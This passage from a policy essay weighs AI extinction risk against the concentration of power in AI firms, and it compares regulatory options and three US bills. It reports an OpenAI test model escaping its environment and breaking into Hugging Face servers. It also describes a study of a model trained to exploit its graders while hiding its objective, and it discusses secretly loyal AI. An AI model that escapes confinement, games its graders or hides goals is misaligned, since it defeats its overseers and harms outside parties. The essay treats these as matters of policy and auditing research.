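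However, the rulers wouldn't be a random sample of people. Twenty-five executives and officials who had seized power together would probably have similar backgrounds and beliefs, so they would have a narrower range of values than 25 strangers. They would also all have been willing to take control of the world, which makes it less likely that an altruist would be among them and more likely that a sadist would.

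## What should be done differently depending on which danger is greater?

A policy that reduces the risk of extinction can increase the risk of corporate feudalism, and vice versa. People who mainly fear extinction tend to want few developers of the most powerful AI systems, because inspectors can watch three companies more closely than 300. People who mainly fear corporate feudalism tend to want many, so that anyone who dislikes one owner's terms can turn to another.

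### Restrict AI or spread it?

The best argument for restriction is that a single mistake might be enough to kill everyone. If each developer of superintelligence had an independent 2% chance of losing control of it, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 6% with three developers and 45% with 30. Sharing AI is also harder to undo than restricting it. A legislature can repeal a licensing law that turns out badly, but a company can't recall a model's weights once it has published them, and anyone with a copy can train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests.

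But repeal is possible only while voters still have influence. Supporters of wide access argue that restricting AI gives power to those who control access, who may use it to stay in charge. *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (Brooks, 2025) warns of "digital feudalism" if the most capable models stay closed, because users couldn't inspect, adapt or control the services they relied on. Outside researchers can also search an open model for faults that its developer missed or hid. Wider access might therefore lower each developer's 2%, though a race between more developers might raise it.

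The conflict is greatest for the newest models. If companies published a model's weights a year after its first release, researchers could spend that year finding out what the model can do before anyone could download it. Customers would then have a free but older alternative. That would protect people better from a company that overcharged for ordinary services than from one whose best AI could overpower a government.

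### What each policy would do

| Policy | Extinction risk | Risk of corporate feudalism |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide halt before superintelligence | Falls, if countries can verify it | Falls, but ordinary automation continues |
| Slowdown | Falls, if developers use the time for safety | Depends on whether rivals can catch up |
| Licensing | Falls | Rises, especially if one official controls the licences |
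| One national project | Uncertain | Rises sharply |
| One international project | Falls, if all the major powers join | Uncertain |
| Open weights | Rises for the most capable models | Falls |
| Antitrust action | Rises if it adds developers | Falls |
| Public shares in AI firms | Changes little | Falls, if the public controls them |
| Audits of whom an AI obeys | Falls | Falls |

Supporters of a halt think it would address both dangers. If nobody builds superintelligence, it can't escape human control, and no ruler can use it to replace soldiers and officials. In October 2025 the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and the public strongly supports it. Senator Bernie Sanders, a longtime critic of concentrated wealth, has called for a similar ban and a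 pause on advanced AI, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026).

This is a strong argument, but it covers the sudden routes to feudalism better than the economic one, which doesn't depend on superintelligence. To block the economic route, a halt would have to start earlier, and it would have to last. If chip factories kept running, a country that broke the agreement years later could immediately train a far larger model. Inspectors would need access to every large data centre, and an exemption for secret military work could leave one government as the only owner of the most powerful AI.

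A slowdown that caps capabilities lets rivals catch up with the leader, whereas one that freezes all training keeps every company in its current position.

Licensing tends to favour large companies because much of the cost of complying is fixed. If complying cost $50 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it, while a start-up with $100 million would spend half. Lawmakers can soften this by exempting small developers, who seldom build the most dangerous models. They can't as easily remove the power that licensing gives officials. Littlejohn's *The Rise of Techno-feudalism* describes the Pentagon's campaign against Anthropic as attempted "corporate murder". A court still let Anthropic sell to companies with no military work, but a licensing authority could have stopped it from selling its next model to anyone.

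Merging American AI companies into a single national project would end the race between them, but it might also convince China to race harder. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson argued in 2024 that merging Western projects into one would probably be a mistake, mainly because it would concentrate power. It would also make it easy for a head of government and the leading developers to form an alliance. Such an alliance is one of the two most likely routes to rule by a tiny group, according to estimates in the Forethought newsletter.

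An international project could divide control among governments that distrust each other, but it would be hard to set up. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority own the world's dangerous atomic materials and plants. The Americans would have kept their bombs until the controls were working, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan. The country with the best AI would likewise be tempted to keep its lead until the controls were working.

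Antitrust action could affect extinction risk differently depending on what it split. Breaking a leading AI developer in two might create another competitor in the race to superintelligence. Separating cloud computing from model development would give customers more freedom without necessarily adding a developer at the frontier. Competition law can also hinder safety. It generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit output, so AI companies that agreed to slow down might need an exemption.

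Public shares would mostly affect who gets the money. Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of that year's dividend money, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto. Residents could still vote him out or elect legislators who would pay more, but they had no private right to the money. A public stake in AI companies would give people the same limited protection. It would do little to prevent extinction, and the conflict of interest that worries Butterick might make a government more reluctant to slow AI down.

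Auditing whom an AI obeys is one of the few measures that clearly help against both dangers. Auditors could use many of the same methods to look for a secret loyalty to a chief executive and for an AI's own hidden goals. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the systems that graded it, then asked four teams to find its hidden objective. Three succeeded. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model, while the others could also study its weights and training data. Auditors therefore need this deeper access, which companies may resist giving. The result may still be too encouraging, because the teams knew there was something to find and a superintelligence might hide its goals better.

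### Does fear of extinction serve the biggest companies?

Two essays from October 2026 argue that extinction warnings will lead to the wrong restrictions. In *Who Owns the Machines?*, Duncan (2026) fears "a handful of companies using the fear to lock everyone else out". Duncan, a software engineer, thinks extinction by AI, like a planet-killing asteroid, deserves somebody's attention but is too improbable to build a policy agenda around. He calls estimates such as Hubinger's "vibes with a percent sign", because there is no record of similar events to check them against. This criticism is fair, but it applies equally to estimates of feudalism.

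Duncan separates the claim that AI will probably kill everyone from the claim that the people giving the warning should be trusted to make AI safe. Someone can accept that superintelligence is dangerous and still not want Anthropic or OpenAI to write the rules.

In *Is the AI Threat a Corporate Strategy?* (2026), Atal Ahmadzai argues that companies try to avoid responsibility for their decisions by describing AI as an independent agent that might "go rogue". His main example is an OpenAI test model that got out of its restricted environment in July and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. He thinks the laboratories stressed the model's autonomy when they should have been explaining their flawed procedures, weak oversight and haste.

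But a model can act in ways nobody intended because its developer was careless, so both explanations can be true. Fear of rogue AI also doesn't have to excuse its makers. The SAFE AI Act, one of three major proposals in Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, nearly the opposite of what Ahmadzai expects.

Anthropic's own draft bill gives the critics better evidence. Tom's Hardware reports in *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* that the bill would apply only when at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were at stake, and that it would effectively make the Commerce Department the only agency able to stop an AI model. A large company would probably find one federal regulator easier to deal with than 50 states. The threshold could also miss the early stages of corporate feudalism, since a company can gain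 control over a government without killing anyone or damaging property.

Many people outside the industry want stricter rules. In September 2026 Common Cause, Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, which mostly campaign on democracy and consumer rights, signed a letter to the Senate alongside groups that work on extinction risk. The signatories, including Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), ask for mandatory government standards, independent audits and no weakening of state laws. Incumbents may still benefit if Congress cites the campaigners' warnings but adopts the companies' draft. Readers can judge whether it does from the text of the bills.

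### Three bills in Congress

As of early December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals for regulating the most advanced AI, and none was law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for testing models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

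| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who tests models** | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| **Who gains most power** | Private testers, with a federal regulator behind them | Officials who approve releases | The Commerce Department |
| **Main checks** | State laws | Outside testers and state laws | Legal safeguards and state laws |
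| **Loss of control** | Partly addressed | Addressed | Addressed most directly |
| **Concentration** | Hardly addressed | Hardly addressed | Partly addressed |

The FRONTIER Act has changed a lot since the summer. An early draft would have given $100 million a year to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body. But IAPP's *A view from DC* notes that the draft relied on private audits and gave no federal agency a veto. The version that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July would have set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan's revised bill leaves stronger state laws in place and adds the power to block models.

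The bill still sets no binding federal safety standards. That limits how much power the government gains, but leaves more to the judgement of companies and their testers. Someone who mainly feared a president controlling AI might therefore prefer this bill, while someone who mainly feared extinction would probably find it too weak.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), written in September, he cited both rogue AI and the failure of self-regulation by technology companies. His bill would require a company to get approval before releasing an advanced model. A president could use that power to pressure a company that refused to help him, because he can fire the Commerce Secretary. Independent testers offer some protection, since a good test report would make it easier for a company to challenge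 a denial of approval in court.

Government control may continue even without the MONITOR Act, though. Hashim and colleagues think the Act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The government has withdrawn Anthropic's models from the market once. A law could make such decisions more predictable and give courts a clearer standard for judging them. If it required approval only for release, it would do less about a company that kept its best AI for itself.

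The SAFE AI Act draft deals with that problem better, because government evaluators would test models before companies used them internally as well as before release. The evaluators might then notice if a chief executive tried to build secretly loyal AI. The draft would also let CAISI limit how fast capabilities grow and require meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research, which might otherwise turn a small lead into an overwhelming one. So although its sponsors present it mainly as a safety bill, the draft could reduce both dangers.

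It would also give the executive branch the most power. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) proposes civil penalties, emergency authority over dangerous models and due process for companies. Due process protects a company that wants to resist the government, but it wouldn't stop a chief executive from helping a president seize power. In that case, the evaluators stationed at the company would be working for the president.

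Delay is another weakness. The emergency powers would start almost immediately, but most of the draft would take effect 18 months after it became law. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, those parts would start only in July 2028. The draft also has just one Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah.

The main provisions of all three bills govern what companies build and release, and do little to limit what a president may do with AI. Congress could, for instance, require military AI to refuse illegal orders, or require officials from more than one branch of government to approve any change in whose orders it follows. Someone who thinks feudalism is the greater danger should give such rules high priority, because a head of government takes part in most of the routes described as likely in the Forethought newsletter.

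### Measures that help against both

Governments could require companies to report what their best AI can do, including AI they haven't released. The public would then learn about dangerous abilities and find out when one company was pulling far ahead. At present a government may have to rely on the company's word, as the NSA did when OpenAI and Anthropic told it about weaknesses in cryptography. Publishing everything has risks, because a detailed description of how a model breaks codes could help criminals. Regulators might need to see more than the public does, which again raises the question of who would oversee them.

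Whistleblowers can reveal what reports leave out. Until 2024, OpenAI made some departing employees choose between giving up valuable shares and promising not to criticise the company. California's frontier AI law, passed in 2025, protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks. But it limits these to risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and it mainly protects staff who work on safety. An engineer who found that a model was secretly loyal to the chief executive might have to rely on older laws that protect reports of illegal acts. A better law would explicitly cover hidden loyalties and also protect contractors and government employees.

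Even good whistleblower protections help only if an employee knows what the company is doing. As AI takes over research, fewer employees will see how a company trains its models, so whistleblowing will become less useful as the dangers grow.

Several independent overseers would be harder to fool or capture than one. If three overseers worked independently and each had a 60% chance of spotting a dangerous fault, at least one would spot it about 94% of the time. But if each also had a 10% chance of wrongly condemning a safe model, 27% of safe models would face at least one objection. One possible compromise is to let any overseer order a short pause, which could be extended only with the approval of a court or a second overseer.

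California could provide a second overseer, and a president who controlled the Commerce Department would not control it. Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom recommended independent testing during training and powers to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency and limit AI that designs its own successors. The plan is not law, but *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, argues that how California carries out its existing law will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

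Overseers also need to be independent of the companies. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on companies' own tests or on assessors the companies choose. The White House has given leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, but an auditor paid by the company it audits has a reason not to upset it. A public fund could pay auditors and assign them to companies.

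Personal ties are a problem as well as payment. Duncan calculates that an engineer who works with 600 people over a decade, each of whom has 600 colleagues, is within two steps of 360,000 people, roughly the San Francisco Bay Area's entire engineering workforce. He admits that this ignores how much their circles overlap, but the overlap strengthens his point that the few people qualified to audit an AI company may well be friends, former colleagues or partners of the people who work there. Auditors from other countries would help, although they too would need to understand the systems.

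Another measure that doesn't concentrate power is securing infrastructure against AI-assisted hacking, Duncan's main worry. Many power and water companies still control their equipment with communication systems that were designed decades ago, have no encryption and often don't properly check who is sending commands. Better security would make it harder for criminals, hostile states or a misaligned AI to shut down these services. It wouldn't stop a superintelligence that could find new weaknesses faster than people fixed them, but it would be worth paying for even if superintelligence never arrived.

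### Does worrying about one danger distract from the other?

The public can worry about both dangers at once. In three survey experiments published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed 10,800 people in the United States and Britain headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern.

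This is good evidence against the claim that a warning about extinction replaces other fears. It is less informative about corporate feudalism, which is a future danger rather than an immediate one. Reading a few headlines is also different from living through months of alarming news, and the experiments measured opinions, not votes or government action.

Later polling supports this. In a Quinnipiac poll cited by Newsweek, 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI and 74% didn't trust the leaders of AI companies, so at least 65% held both views. This distrust suggests that safety rules written by the companies would be unpopular, though it isn't the same as fear of feudalism.

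Legislators can deal with fewer concerns at once. After an autumn of extinction warnings, for example, the three bills in Congress had detailed plans for testing models but few provisions aimed at the power of the models' owners. But the warnings may not have caused this gap. As Schiff admits, Congress also failed to regulate social media, and hardly any politician was talking about extinction then. Without the alarm about AI, Congress might have had no bills to which it could add rules on concentration of power.

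The trade-off is clearest for specialists. A researcher who spends a year studying how models deceive their graders can't spend that year on competition law, and few people are trained for either. That is a good reason to fund separate teams according to how neglected each danger is. The trade-off matters less for work that addresses both dangers. For example, an auditor who already has access to a model's weights and training data could look for a hidden loyalty to its owner with little extra work.
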